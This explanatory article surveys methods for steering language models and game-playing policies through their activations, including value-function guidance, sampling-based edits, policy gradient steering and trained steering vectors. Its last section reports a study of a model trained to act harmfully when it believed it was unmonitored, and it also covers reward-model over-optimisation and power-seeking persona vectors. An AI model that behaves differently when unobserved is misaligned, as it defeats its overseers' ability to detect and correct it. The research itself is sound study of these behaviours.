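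2. Score each finished response with a reward model, a network trained to predict which responses people prefer.
3. Train a small network V to predict that reward from the activation at any token.
4. During generation, climb V's gradient at every token before choosing the next one.

The training loss is (V(h_t) − target)². At the last token the target is the reward, and at every earlier token it is V's own output at the next token, which the training treats as a constant. The reward thus works its way back from the end of the response to the beginning. During generation, the edit u starts at zero and follows

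u ← u + α∇V(h + u)

usually for 100 steps. The value function in this version has about 34 million parameters, so 100 forward and backward passes take nearly 7 billion multiplications per token, about as many as a 7-billion-parameter language model needs for the token itself.

The training data are a larger burden. *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models* (Kanai, Yoshida and colleagues, 2025) reports that RE-Control used 349,000 prompts from SHP, a dataset of Reddit questions with human preferences between answers. If each response has 128 tokens and each activation has 4,096 two-byte numbers, the recorded activations take up over 350 gigabytes.

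### Between an attribute and a return

An attribute model, the return and a value function give different scores at the word "dull" in the review "The film was dull at first, but I loved it". The attribute model gives a low score. The return is 1 because the review ends positively. The value function gives about 0.3, the average return over possible endings.

A value function's labels, like returns, come from the outcomes of the model's own rollouts. The value function is also differentiable with respect to the activation, as an attribute model is, so RE-Control can follow its gradient before the response ends. A return has no such gradient because it is a number assigned to a finished response.

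However, V learns to predict rewards and may not learn what causes them. If polite questions tend to get highly rated answers, V may increase along a direction for politeness, even though editing the activations can't make the user's question more polite.

Editing the last layer adds another problem, because the model doesn't use that layer's output when it processes later tokens. The edit therefore affects the rest of the response only by changing which token comes next. V(h + u) predicts the reward as if the model had reached the activation h + u without being edited, and V's training doesn't ensure that the tokens u makes more likely lead to better responses.

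When Kanai and colleagues ran RE-Control on Llama-3-8B, climbing the value function barely changed what the model was likely to write. The steered model's KL divergence from the original was only 0.17 over a whole response, less than the 0.19 produced by shifting a single choice between two words from 50/50 to 80/20. With Gemma3-4B and another reward model, the text became almost pure repetition. Poor settings may partly explain these failures, because Ashrafi and colleagues got much better results from the original code.

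### Training the value function on preferences: Pref-CTRL

RE-Control's value function learns from one score per response, while the datasets contain pairs in which a person preferred one answer to another. Ashrafi and colleagues add two terms to the training loss to make use of the pairs:

−log σ(V(preferred) − V(rejected))

(V(generated) − V(preferred))²

σ is the logistic function, and V takes the activation at the end of each answer. The first term widens the gap between the values of the two human answers. It is 0.69 when V gives both the same value and 0.13 when the preferred answer's value is 2 higher. The second term keeps the value of the model's own answer close to that of the preferred one, to discourage over-optimisation. Generation is the same as in RE-Control.

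The tests used 1,000 prompts each from SHP and HH-RLHF, a dataset about helpful and harmless conversation. The win rate is the share of prompts on which a judge model rates the steered answer above the human-preferred one. For Vicuna-7B on SHP, Pref-CTRL raised the win rate from 66.8% to 73.5% with a Llama judge and from 66.7% to 70.0% with a DeepSeek judge, but only from 53.5% to 53.7% with GPT-5.1. Over both datasets and both language models, the average gain was 2.1 points with the Llama judge and 0.6 with GPT-5.1. The value functions also transferred without retraining to two other datasets, where Pref-CTRL led RE-Control by about 2 points.

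The results for Vicuna-7B on HH-RLHF show how much the reward and the judges' assessments can differ. DPO, in the last row, fine-tunes the language model itself on preference pairs.

| Method | Average reward | Win rate, Llama judge | Win rate, DeepSeek judge | Win rate, GPT-5.1 judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Control | −5.41 | 81.9% | 85.4% | 73.3% |
| RE-Control with the preference-gap term only | −5.36 | 80.7% | 82.5% | 72.4% |
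| Pref-CTRL | −5.29 | 82.9% | 85.6% | 74.6% |
| DPO | −5.59 | 85.1% | 89.0% | 81.2% |

Adding only the preference-gap term raised the average reward but lowered the win rate with all three judges. DPO had the lowest reward and the highest win rates. When the researchers climbed the value function V, the reward peaked at 100 steps of size 0.5 and fell when they increased either number, which suggests that the larger edits were exploiting errors in V.

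### Revising one response by trial and error: LatentSeek

*Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space* (2025) presents a method that optimises the reward directly, without a separate value model or token-by-token edits. Several other methods do the same by searching for an edit that suits one prompt. They generate complete responses, score them, adjust the edit and try again. All three methods below edit the pre-logit state, the activation that the model converts into token scores, and use a separate edit for each position.

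LatentSeek, from Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Seek in the Dark*, applies this to mathematics problems. The model first writes an ordinary step-by-step solution and then scores it, following a prompt that asks it to check the work. LatentSeek keeps the activations z_t for the first part of the solution, for example the first 20%, and updates each one by

z_t ← z_t + ηR ∇ log p(x_t | z_t)

where x_t is the token just produced, R the reward and η the step size. The model then writes a new solution from the changed activations. This repeats until the reward passes a threshold or the attempts run out, typically after ten. Most problems need fewer than three. Each gradient passes only through the final scoring step, so the main cost is writing and checking a new solution each time.

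The rewards lie between −1 and 0, so the method searches by rejection. When each update uses one solution, a negative reward always lowers the probability of the tokens just produced. In the invented two-word model, if "wonderful" and "dull" each have a probability of 50%, the software might pick "wonderful" and receive a reward of −1. The gradient is then (0.5, −0.5, 0), so a step of 0.7 lowers the probability of "wonderful" to 33%, and the next attempt uses "dull".

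Across five models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, LatentSeek raised average accuracy on GSM8K from 73.4% to 83.3%. Choosing the best of a similar number of samples gave 80.5%. On MATH-500, a harder set, accuracy rose from 60.8% to 64.6%. Accuracy here means agreement with the known solutions, so LatentSeek does more than raise the score a model gives its own answers.

Much of LatentSeek's gain may come from formatting. Without LatentSeek, Qwen2.5-1.5B solved 68% of the GSM8K problems when told to put the answer in a box and 15% when told to use a structured data format. LatentSeek raised the score by 3 points with the boxed format and by 29 points with the structured one. In some tests, LatentSeek also used an extra reward for correct formatting.

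The self-assigned reward improved accuracy by an average of 7.9 points across three benchmarks and two prompt formats, compared with 19.1 points for a perfect verifier that had access to the right answers. Li and colleagues also found that the model often reached the right answer through intermediate text that people couldn't understand, which means nobody can check those steps. They take the unreadable text as a sign that a model's best reasoning need not resemble a person's.

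### Sampling edits and averaging the best: AISP

Kanai and colleagues use no gradients at all. Their method, adaptive importance sampling on pre-logits (AISP), adds random noise to the pre-logit state at every position and generates 32 responses, each with different noise. A reward model scores them. The next round centres its noise on a weighted average of the noise from this round, and in the first round the weights are

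wᵢ ∝ exp(rᵢ / λ)

where rᵢ is the reward of response i. Later rounds also penalise noise far from zero, to keep the model near its original behaviour. With λ = 0.3, a response with a reward of −2 gets 28 times the weight of one with −3. As λ approaches zero, the best response gets all the weight, and a single round is the same as picking the best of 32 samples. The full method runs 32 rounds and returns the best of all 1,024 responses.

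The natural baseline is best-of-N, which draws 1,024 ordinary samples and keeps the one with the highest reward. For Llama-3-8B on SHP, AISP reached an average reward of −1.39, compared with −2.38 for best-of-N. AISP had the highest reward in 11 of 12 settings.

The difference was smaller when GPT-4 judged the answers. On SHP, AISP's answer won 46% of the comparisons and best-of-N's won 38%. On HH-RLHF the figures were 39% and 37%, although AISP had the higher reward there in every setting. Both methods select the answer that one reward model scores highest, so a small improvement in that score may reflect the reward model's quirks as much as a better answer.

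A larger change to the model does not necessarily produce a higher reward. With λ = 0.1, the KL divergence was 141 and the reward was −2.15, while with λ = 1, the KL divergence was 19 and the reward was −2.12.

One round took 7.75 seconds on an A100 GPU for 128-token responses. At that rate, 32 rounds take over four minutes per prompt. Best-of-N is about as slow if it also generates 32 samples at a time, but its batches are independent and can run in parallel.

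### Limiting the side effects: MISVO

Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, try to raise the reward while changing the model's output as little as possible. Their method, MISVO, generates K responses in each round and compares every reward Rᵢ with the average R̄ᵢ of the others. It then estimates the gradient for the edit at position t as

g_t = (1/K) Σ (Rᵢ − R̄ᵢ) Wᵀ(eᵢ − pᵢ)

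Here W is the matrix that converts activations into token scores, pᵢ holds the token probabilities at that position in response i, and eᵢ is 1 for the chosen token and 0 for the rest. Tokens from better-than-average responses become more likely, and tokens from worse ones less likely. The reward can come from any source because the method doesn't compute its gradient.

The update also contains a penalty:

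u_t ← u_t + η(g_t − λF_t u_t)

For small edits, ½uᵀFu approximates the KL divergence from the original model. The term uᵀFu is the variance of the changes in the token scores, weighted by the original probabilities. In the two-word model, an edit of (0.7, −0.7, 0) changes the scores by 0.7 and −0.7. The variance is 0.49, so the estimated divergence is 0.245, compared with a true value of 0.20. An edit of (0.7, 0.7, 0) raises both scores equally and doesn't change the probabilities, so its penalty is zero. A penalty based on the edit's length would be the same for both edits.

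Entesari and colleagues compared the methods using the same number of samples per prompt, 256 for the two smaller models and 1,024 for the larger ones. They scored the methods on SHP by the reward of the best response found, and on MBPP+, a set of programming problems, by the share of unit tests that the best program passed.

| Model | SHP, best-of-N | SHP, AISP | SHP, MISVO | MBPP+, best-of-N | MBPP+, AISP | MBPP+, MISVO |
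|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5 1.2B | 8.70 | 9.09 | 9.29 | 70.3% | 67.5% | 73.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 9.10 | 9.27 | 9.56 | 73.9% | 74.2% | 76.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 9.78 | 11.07 | 10.80 | 73.3% | 70.8% | 73.3% |
| Phi-4 14B | 9.81 | 10.00 | 10.25 | not tested | not tested | not tested |

MISVO had the best score in five of the seven comparisons and tied with best-of-N in another. The programming results are stronger evidence than reward model scores, since a program either passes a test or doesn't. But the search uses the same tests that determine the final score, so the results show how well each method finds a passing program when it can check its attempts. They don't show that steering would help with tests the search didn't use.

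The penalty limited the change to the model. On 100 SHP prompts with the smallest model, MISVO's KL divergence was 48, versus 162 for the same search without a penalty and 304 for AISP, and its reward was the highest of the three. Entesari and colleagues measured the divergence on text from the unsteered model, so it may not match the divergence on steered text. They also acknowledge that on SHP, the same reward model guides the search and scores the result. They don't report preferences from an independent judge, so it is unclear whether people would prefer the answers.

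With the same number of samples, one prompt on Gemma 3 4B took 79 seconds with best-of-N, 196 with AISP and 167 with MISVO, so best-of-N could have drawn about twice as many samples in the time MISVO took. MISVO also used 39 GB of memory, over three times as much as best-of-N. The edits fit only the prompt that produced them, so each new prompt needs another 256 responses.

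## Vectors estimated from the returns of rollouts

MISVO learns from the rewards of whole responses but fits each edit to a single prompt. Policy gradient steering (PGS), which Poupart and colleagues published in July 2026, uses much the same gradient estimate but averages it over many decisions and stores the result as a single vector. Someone who can score a policy's behaviour can therefore build a steering vector without writing examples of the behaviour. The evidence for PGS so far comes from small game-playing networks, not language models.

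### From expected return to a steering vector

Suppose we add the same small vector δ to a policy's activation at every decision. The expected return J then depends on δ, and its gradient at δ = 0 points in the direction in which a small edit raises the return fastest. Backpropagation can't compute this gradient directly, because no differentiable path connects an activation to an outcome such as a completed pass in a football match ten steps later.

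REINFORCE, which PPLM's designers considered and rejected as too slow, gets around this. For a single decision, the expected return is Σ π(a)G(a), where π(a) is the probability of action a and G(a) is the return that follows it. The edit changes the probabilities but not what each action earns, so the gradient is Σ G(a)∇π(a). Since ∇π(a) = π(a)∇log π(a),

∇J = Σ π(a) G(a) ∇log π(a)

This is the average of G∇log π over the actions the policy takes, so one can estimate it by sampling actions from the policy and averaging. Only the log-probability needs a derivative, so the reward can come from a game engine, a person or anything else that produces a number.

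*Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, 1992) introduced REINFORCE for training a network's weights. It proved that when all weights share one learning rate, the average update points in the direction of the gradient of the expected reward. This result also applies to steering, because a vector added at every decision acts like an extra bias, which is an ordinary weight.

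Williams also subtracts a baseline b from the reward. The probabilities always sum to one, so Σ π(a)∇log π(a) = Σ ∇π(a) = 0. Subtracting any number that doesn't depend on the chosen action therefore leaves the expected gradient unchanged. The theory doesn't determine which baseline is best.

The PGS vector is then the average, over all recorded decisions, of

ρ_t (G_t − b(o_t)) ∇_h log π(a_t | o_t)

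where o_t is what the policy observed at step t, a_t the action it took and G_t the return from that step onward. The factor ρ_t equals 1 when the policy produced its own rollouts. If the return is discounted, the exact gradient would also multiply each term by γ^t, but the formula leaves this out and so gives late decisions the same weight as early ones.

### A two-action example

Suppose a policy has an activation of two numbers and chooses between two actions. It scores each action by the dot product of the activation with that action's weight vector, then applies the softmax to the scores. Let the weight vectors be (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the activation (1, 1). Both scores are 1, so each action has a probability of 50%.

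For a softmax, the gradient of an action's log-probability is its own weight vector minus the average weight vector, which here is (0.5, 0.5). The gradients are therefore (0.5, −0.5) for the first action and (−0.5, 0.5) for the second. Suppose the policy tries each action once, the first earns +1 and the second earns −1. The average return is zero, so the baseline is zero, and the two terms are

(+1) × (0.5, −0.5) = (0.5, −0.5)

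(−1) × (−0.5, 0.5) = (0.5, −0.5)

Their average is v = (0.5, −0.5). Rewarding the first action and penalising the second both push the activation the same way.

To see why a baseline helps, suppose the returns are instead 11 and 9, and by chance the policy takes the second action twice and the first once. Without a baseline, the average is about (−1.17, 1.17), which favours the worse action because it came up more often. With a baseline of 10, the average is (0.5, −0.5) again.

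Poupart and colleagues point out that labelled examples fit the same framework, with a return of +1 for each positive rollout and −1 for each negative one. The vector would still differ from a contrastive one. Both actions in the example start from the same activation, so the contrastive vector, which is the difference between the activations, would be zero.

### Setting the strength from a KL budget

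The length of v depends on the scale of the rewards, which is often arbitrary. PGS therefore chooses α by how far the action probabilities may move, measured by KL divergence. The divergence is zero at α = 0 and never negative, so it starts out flat and, for small α, grows with the square of α:

KL ≈ ½α² vᵀFv

F is the activation-space Fisher matrix, the average of ∇log π ∇log πᵀ over observations and over actions drawn from the policy. The quantity vᵀFv is the average squared rate at which an action's log-probability changes as α rises. Setting the approximation equal to a budget ε gives

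α = √(2ε / vᵀFv)

In the two-action example, the dot product of v with the gradient is 0.5 for the first action and −0.5 for the second. Both squares are 0.25, so vᵀFv = 0.25. A budget of 0.1 gives α = √(0.2/0.25), or about 0.89. The activation becomes (1.45, 0.55), and the first action's probability rises from 50% to 71%. The actual KL divergence from the old distribution to the new one is about 0.097, close to the budget of 0.1.

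Doubling v halves α and leaves the edit unchanged, so a budget of 0.1 means the same for a vector of any length. But the formula scales every vector to use the full budget, even one that is mostly noise, so a random vector at the same KL divergence is an important control.

The approximation gets worse when the change is large or the starting probabilities are very uneven. With a budget of 1, the example produces a divergence of 0.78. If the first action instead starts at 1%, a budget of 0.1 raises it to about 47% and produces a divergence of 0.59, nearly six times the budget. The budget also applies to the average divergence over observations, so some decisions can change a lot while most barely change.

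*Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015) uses the same formula to set the size of weight updates, then shrinks each update until the actual divergence is within the limit. Without that check, the algorithm occasionally made updates that ruined the policy. Poupart and colleagues suggest a similar check as future work. In their main football test, the measured divergence for PGS was 0.12, above the target of 0.1.

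A KL budget can also set the strength of contrastive vectors. *SteerCheck* (2026) searches for the strength that produces a fixed KL divergence on neutral prompts, instead of calculating it with a formula. *FishBack* (2026) applies the same quadratic approximation to edits of a transformer's residual stream.

The formula changes only the length of v, but another direction may increase the return more within the same budget. To first order, the best direction is F⁻¹v. Suppose v = (1, 1) and F has 1 and 9 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so changing the second coordinate changes the policy more. With a budget of 0.1, the predicted gain in return is 0.28 along v and 0.47 along F⁻¹v = (1, 1/9). Poupart and colleagues also leave this change of direction to future work.

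### Learning from another policy's rollouts

If a policy rarely shows the desired behaviour, its own rollouts contain little to learn from. Rollouts from another policy μ may contain more, but μ chooses actions with different probabilities. PGS corrects for this with the ratio

ρ_t = π(a_t | o_t) / μ(a_t | o_t)

Suppose μ takes the first action in the example 80% of the time. Out of ten decisions, eight have a ratio of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and two have a ratio of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. Each action then has a total weight of 5, as it would if the steered policy had made the choices. But an action that μ takes 1% of the time and π takes 50% gets a weight of 50, so a few decisions can dominate the average.

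The ratio doesn't correct for how often each situation occurs. Data from a football team that passes well will include many positions that a team relying on pressure seldom reaches, and these remain common after the correction. The returns also depend on what μ did after the decision, which may differ from what the steered policy would do.

The ratio comes from the algorithm in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic* (Degris, White and Sutton, 2012). Its objective weights each state by how often μ visits it, and the algorithm drops one term of the gradient because it is hard to estimate. *Global Optimality and Finite Sample Analysis of Softmax Off-Policy Actor Critic* (2021) notes that practitioners usually correct only for the actions, and that the resulting update is no longer true gradient ascent. *Off-Policy Policy Gradient with State Distribution Correction* (Liu, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2019)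 also corrects for the states by estimating how often each policy visits them. In simulations, this method found significantly better policies than methods without that correction. Poupart and colleagues describe their ratio as an approximation and mention more complete corrections as future work.

### Chess puzzles

The chess test checks whether separate vectors for three tactics still work when added together. The tactics are the fork (attacking two pieces at once), the pin (attacking a piece that shields a more valuable one) and the skewer (attacking a valuable piece that exposes another when it moves). The test uses Maia, a family of chess networks that *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) introduced to predict the moves of human players at different skill levels. The main tests use the version for players rated 1500.

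For each tactic, Poupart and colleagues took 40 puzzles from the chess site Lichess and gave a reward of 1 for the listed solution and 0 for any other move. They calibrated each vector separately to a KL budget of 0.1, then measured how much it raised the log-probability of the solution on new puzzles. To combine the tactics, they added the three vectors without rescaling the sum.

The comparison methods all involve training. LoRA trains compact changes to the weights, ReFT trains a small edit that depends on the current activation, and fine-tuning here changes all the weights in six convolutional layers. PGS took one gradient step, and each of the others took three.

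| Method | Numbers stored for three tactics | Gain from one tactic's edit | Gain from all three edits | KL divergence with all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReFT | 9,288 | 0.378 | 0.761 | 0.66 |
| LoRA | 46,080 | 0.378 | 0.803 | 0.66 |
| Fine-tuning | 663,552 | 0.382 | 0.807 | 0.67 |
| PGS | 1,152 | 0.403 | 0.804 | 0.69 |

A gain of 0.403 multiplies the probability of the solution by about 1.5 on a typical puzzle, and a gain of 0.804 multiplies it by about 2.2. PGS matched LoRA while storing one-fortieth as many numbers. For each of three tactics, it stores one number per channel for 64 channels in each of six blocks. A vector from any other source would take the same space at those sites, so the small size has little to do with policy gradients.

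The ranking of the four methods changed with the version of Maia. For all three tactics together, PGS had the smallest gain on the version for players rated 1100 (0.897, against 0.919 to 0.931 for the others). On the version for players rated 1900, it had the second-largest gain (0.928, against 0.933 for ReFT).

Every tactic gained more with all three vectors than with its own vector alone. Poupart and colleagues take this to mean that the tactics are compatible and reinforce one another, but the three vectors may also point in largely the same direction. Under the quadratic approximation, three unrelated edits with a divergence of 0.1 each would have a combined divergence of 0.3, and three identical edits would have 0.9. The actual combined divergence was 0.69, so the edits overlap a lot, and adding them partly amounts to steering harder in one shared direction. The paper doesn't report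 results for a single tactic's vector at a divergence of 0.69, which would have been a useful comparison.

The choice of layer mattered more than the amount of data. For single tactics, PGS achieved a gain of 0.417 when steering only the first block and 0.152 when steering only the last. Applying the combined vectors at the policy head, which turns the activations into move scores, made the solutions less likely than they were without steering. Five puzzles per tactic were enough for a gain of 0.360, and going from 40 to 80 added almost nothing.

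A version of the vector with a separate number for every square of the board did worse, gaining only 0.208 despite storing 64 times as many numbers. Perhaps it was fitted to the particular squares that mattered in those 40 puzzles, which would be of little use in new positions.

This experiment tests only part of the method. Each puzzle is a single decision with a known correct move, so Poupart and colleagues computed the gradient of the expected reward exactly, without sampling games or tracing credit back from a later outcome. Somebody still had to know the better move, which was the main obstacle to writing contrastive pairs for chess. The steered networks also never played a game, and Poupart and colleagues say that the puzzle scores measure tactical preference, not playing strength.

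### Football

Football is a better test of learning from returns because rewards arrive later and many players contribute to them. Poupart and colleagues used the Google Research Football simulator and four team policies that other researchers had trained. In the main test, they steered a team that relies on group pressure. This team wins the ball back often but completes only about six passes per match. They rewarded completed passes and calibrated every method to a KL budget of 0.1.

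| Method | Passes attempted per match | Passes completed per match (± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 12.8 | 6.0 ± 4.6 |
| Random vector | 17.8 | 5.6 ± 6.6 |
| ReFT | 26.0 | 16.0 ± 13.5 |
| LoRA | 56.4 | 32.0 ± 17.7 |
| Fine-tuning | 10.0 | 4.8 ± 6.5 |
| PGS | 64.0 | 29.8 ± 16.0 |

PGS raised the number of completed passes about fivefold, while the random vector had no effect at a similar KL divergence, so the vector's direction matters. This gap looks too large to be noise even with so few matches, but results varied so much between matches that the difference between PGS and LoRA could easily be noise. The team completed about 47% of its attempted passes both with and without PGS, so the increase came from attempting more passes. Its average goal difference went from +0.2 to −0.4 with PGS, which is well within the noise.

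Poupart and colleagues also built vectors from matches against each of three other teams and tested them against all four opponents. Every vector raised the average number of completed passes against every opponent. The vector built from the matches with the most passing had the strongest effect.

The results for other teams and behaviours were much less encouraging. The next table gives averages over five matches, using vectors from either the team's own rollouts or those of the team best at the behaviour.

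| Behaviour | Team | Unsteered | Vector from own rollouts | Vector from the best team's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed passes | Defensive passing | 116.0 | 133.6 | – |
| Completed passes | Flank passing | 70.2 | 28.2 | 53.0 |
| Completed passes | Group pressure | 6.0 | 12.0 | 7.8 |
| Completed passes | Offensive passing | 49.2 | 64.4 | 49.0 |
| Winning the ball back | Defensive passing | 26.0 | 25.6 | 26.6 |
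| Winning the ball back | Flank passing | 35.6 | 35.0 | 31.6 |
| Winning the ball back | Group pressure | 91.6 | 86.2 | – |
| Winning the ball back | Offensive passing | 40.8 | 42.6 | 43.2 |
| Shots | Defensive passing | 7.2 | 5.6 | 13.8 |
| Shots | Flank passing | 9.4 | 13.4 | 8.8 |
| Shots | Group pressure | 10.6 | 9.4 | 8.2 |
| Shots | Offensive passing | 23.6 | 15.2 | – |

The rewarded behaviour increased in only 9 of the 21 cases, about what one would expect if the vectors had no useful effect. Passing by the flank-passing team fell by more than half when the vector came from its own rollouts. Winning the ball back is a team effort, and its frequency hardly changed. Poupart and colleagues suggest that it requires working out which player deserves the credit.

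Even for the group-pressure team's passing, the effect depended heavily on the settings. One series of tests varied the discount γ, with an unsteered average of 7.4 completed passes:

| γ | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed passes | 8.8 | 29.8 | 18.2 | 19.6 | 8.4 | 9.0 | 7.2 |

With γ = 0, only the action at the moment of the reward gets credit, and by then the player has probably already kicked the ball. With γ near 1, every decision gets credit for passes much later in the match, most of which had nothing to do with it. PGS worked best with γ = 0.25, where a reward two steps later counts for about 6% of its full value. The sweep over γ is noisy, but there is no evidence in it that PGS can link an outcome to decisions made much earlier in play.

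The choice of baseline may also matter. In another series, the unsteered team completed 1.8 passes. PGS raised this to 15.2 without a baseline, 18.2 with a baseline trained to predict returns from observations, and 25.6 with each trajectory's average return as the baseline. The standard deviations ranged from 14 to 20, so none of these variants is clearly better than the others.

Rollouts from the defensive-passing team gave the largest increase. A vector from that team's rollouts against the group-pressure team raised the group-pressure team's completed passes from 9.0 to 48.2. Without the off-policy ratio, the figure was 37.2, so the ratio may help, but the gap is small compared with the variation between matches. Strangely, a vector from the same team's rollouts raised completed passes only to 7.8 in the larger table. The two tests used different match data, and the paper doesn't explain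 why this made such a difference.

Poupart and colleagues also tried steering towards better match results. They used rollouts against the defensive-passing team to steer the group-pressure team, whose average goal difference against that opponent rose from −1.0 to +0.2. When the steered team played against its own unsteered policy, its goal difference fell from +0.2 to −0.4. Both changes could easily be due to chance.

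### What the method needs

PGS needs rollouts with scores, access to the activations, and a backward pass from each action's log-probability to the layer being steered. It doesn't need contrast pairs, a classifier or a differentiable reward. If the rollouts come from another policy, calculating the ratio also requires the probability that policy gave to each action. The backward passes are needed only to build the vector, so applying it takes no more compute than applying a contrastive one.

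The scores must also vary. If every recorded decision has the same return, subtracting the average leaves only zeros, so the vector is zero. The policy must be somewhat uncertain too, because the gradient of an action's log-probability vanishes as its probability approaches 100%. PGS therefore has no passes to reinforce if a team never attempts one, which is one reason to use another team's rollouts.

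Entesari and colleagues note that even a separate edit at every position of a response can produce only some of the possible output distributions. PGS adds the same vector at every decision, so it can't steer attack and defence differently unless the later layers turn that vector into different changes.

The chess and football tests did not include a contrastive baseline, so they are not evidence that PGS works better than a mean difference. The football test could easily have included one by comparing activations shortly before completed passes with those at other times. Poupart and colleagues compared PGS with contrastive methods only in a small gridworld, where a policy chooses between two routes.

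In a language model, a vector added at one token also affects later tokens through attention, so PGS would have to include the edits at all earlier positions in the gradient for each token. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) does use policy gradients to find steering vectors for language models, but it trains them over many updates instead of estimating them in one step.

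## Steering vectors trained by repeated optimisation

Policy gradient steering computes a gradient at the unsteered model and moves in that fixed direction. Repeated optimisation instead trains the vector as a parameter. Each step adds the vector to the model's activations, measures a loss on the model's output, and adjusts the vector slightly. The next step then computes a new gradient with the adjusted vector in place. The model's weights stay frozen, and the finished vector can be used like any other stored vector.

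*ChainSearch* (2026) uses a simple version as a control for probe and contrastive vectors. Its loss is low when the steered model gives a correct answer a high probability:

L(v) = −(1/T) Σ log p(a_t | a_1 … a_{t−1}, h + v)

where a_1 to a_T are the tokens of the answer. In the invented two-word model, let "wonderful" be the answer, start v at zero and use a learning rate of 1. The first step is (0.5, −0.5, 0), which raises the probability of "wonderful" from 50% to 73%. The gradient there is smaller, so the second step is (0.27, −0.27, 0) and the probability rises to 82%. A third step brings it to 87%.

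Training sets both the length and the direction of the vector v, but in this example the loss keeps falling as v gets longer, so training needs another stopping criterion. *ChainSearch* keeps the vector with the lowest validation loss. It then tests separately whether the steered model's own answers improve, because the loss only measures the probability of a fixed answer after text that the unsteered model wrote.

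### Training on preference pairs

Contrastive activation addition relies on the activations at an answer letter supplied to the model. The model usually goes on to justify that answer, but Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models*, found cases where it argued against it, especially when the answer was unethical. One question asked whether to keep a hidden gold deposit without telling the authorities. Llama 2 7B Chat advised against keeping it, even when it was given the letter for keeping it and a contrastive wealth-seeking vector was added.

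Their own method, bi-directional preference optimisation (BiPO), trains on questions with two complete responses, one showing the target behaviour (r_T) and one showing its opposite (r_O). Let π_v(r) be the probability of response r with v added, and π_0(r) its probability without steering. The quantity

Δ(v) = log [π_v(r_T) / π_0(r_T)] − log [π_v(r_O) / π_0(r_O)]

measures how much the vector favours the target response over the other one. The loss is

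L = −log σ(dβ Δ(dv))

where σ is the logistic function, β controls how far the model may move from its original behaviour, and d is +1 or −1, chosen at random for each update. This is the DPO loss, with a vector as the trained parameter instead of the model's weights.

With β = 1, the loss is 0.69 when v is zero. If adding v doubles the probability of the target response and halves that of its opposite, the loss for d = +1 is 0.22. If subtracting v has the same effect, the loss for d = −1 is 1.61. The random sign thus discourages vectors that push the model the same way whether added or subtracted. However, the loss depends only on the gap between the responses, so a vector can reduce it by making both less likely, provided the probability of the opposite response falls by a larger factor.

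At v = 0, the gradient points towards raising log π(r_T) and lowering log π(r_O) for either sign of d. This is nearly the policy gradient estimate with a return of +1 for each target response and −1 for each opposite one. BiPO differs from policy gradient mainly after the first step.

Cao and colleagues had GPT-4 grade open-ended answers from 1 to 4. For Llama 2 7B Chat, adding the power-seeking vector raised the average grade from 1.67 to 2.38, and subtracting it lowered the grade to 1.20. Adding the wealth-seeking vector raised the grade from 1.46 to 1.89, and subtracting it lowered the grade to 1.25. Two kinds of mean-difference vector, one from multiple-choice questions and one from free-form responses, moved the grades less. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training, because the multiple-choice vectors came from a different kind of data and the free-form method selected its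 layer by a different rule.

Adding the wealth-seeking vector to the power-seeking one raised the power-seeking grade further, to 2.67. Cao and colleagues call this synergy, but the increase could also mean that the two vectors partly point in the same direction, as the chess vectors seemed to.

### Training the strength, and what it can cost

*Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives stronger evidence that training helps. Its experiments use AxBench, a benchmark that scores from 0 to 2 how well a steered model works a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its answers while still following the user's instructions. Mean-difference vectors scored 0.30 on Gemma-2-2B and 0.32 on Gemma-2-9B. Vectors trained to reproduce example responses scored 0.66 and 0.79, and vectors trained on preference pairs scored 0.76 and 0.89.

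These scores depend on how training handles the strength α. When α stayed at 1, trained vectors scored only 0.07 and 0.02. One likely reason is that Adam, the usual optimiser, moves each entry of v by roughly the learning rate per step, however large the gradient is. Each entry of the edit αv then moves by about α times the learning rate, so a small α makes training slow.

Bao and colleagues train α together with v, starting α at a multiple of √n, where n is the number of entries in the activation. Vectors trained this way on example responses scored 0.74 and 0.82 without a separate search for the best strength for each concept.

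Adding the same vectors at every token severely reduced arithmetic accuracy. The table gives accuracy on a small version of GSM8K, averaged over 50 concepts.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 79.0% | 93.0% | 97.0% |
| Prompt asking for the concept | 61.0% | 88.6% | 93.4% |
| Trained vector at every token | 10.7% | 8.6% | 6.6% |
| Trained vector at four prompt tokens | 50.5% | 68.4% | 78.2% |

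Mentioning an unrelated concept in a maths solution is a distraction, which is probably why even prompting for the concept lowered accuracy. Applying the vectors at every token lowered it far more. Training separate vectors for the first two and last two tokens of the prompt avoided much of this loss, but on the two smaller models these vectors were less effective at bringing out the concept after the long maths prompts.

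Cao and colleagues found almost no side effects. With their persona vectors, the model's accuracy on 1,710 MMLU questions stayed between 45.4% and 46.0%, compared with 45.9% unsteered. Those vectors probably disturbed the model less than vectors that force a concept into every answer. MMLU is also less sensitive to such disturbance, because the model only has to choose an option, while a worked solution can go wrong at any token.

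### Vectors from a single example

Training a steering vector can take far less data than computing a mean difference usually does. One prompt is enough to train a vector that makes a chosen continuation more or less likely, or that makes one continuation more likely and another less likely. This is useful when researchers can't collect examples of a bad behaviour because they don't know which inputs trigger it.

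Researchers tried this on a model trained to misbehave in role-play scenarios. It chose the harmful action when the prompt implied that nobody was monitoring it, and the harmless one otherwise. The researchers trained each vector on a single prompt where the model chose the harmless action. On new prompts where it did the same, adding the best vector switched it to the harmful action 93% of the time. Subtracting that vector on prompts where the model had chosen the harmful action switched it to the harmless one 83% of the time, although training had included no such prompt. An earlier attempt with contrastive vectors had produced harmful choices whether the researchers added or subtracted the vector.

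The 93% and 83% figures are for the best vector, and results varied considerably with the training example. Testing a few candidates on validation prompts helps find a good one. Vectors trained on different examples of the same behaviour also had very low cosine similarity, so a vector that works is not necessarily the model's only direction for that behaviour.

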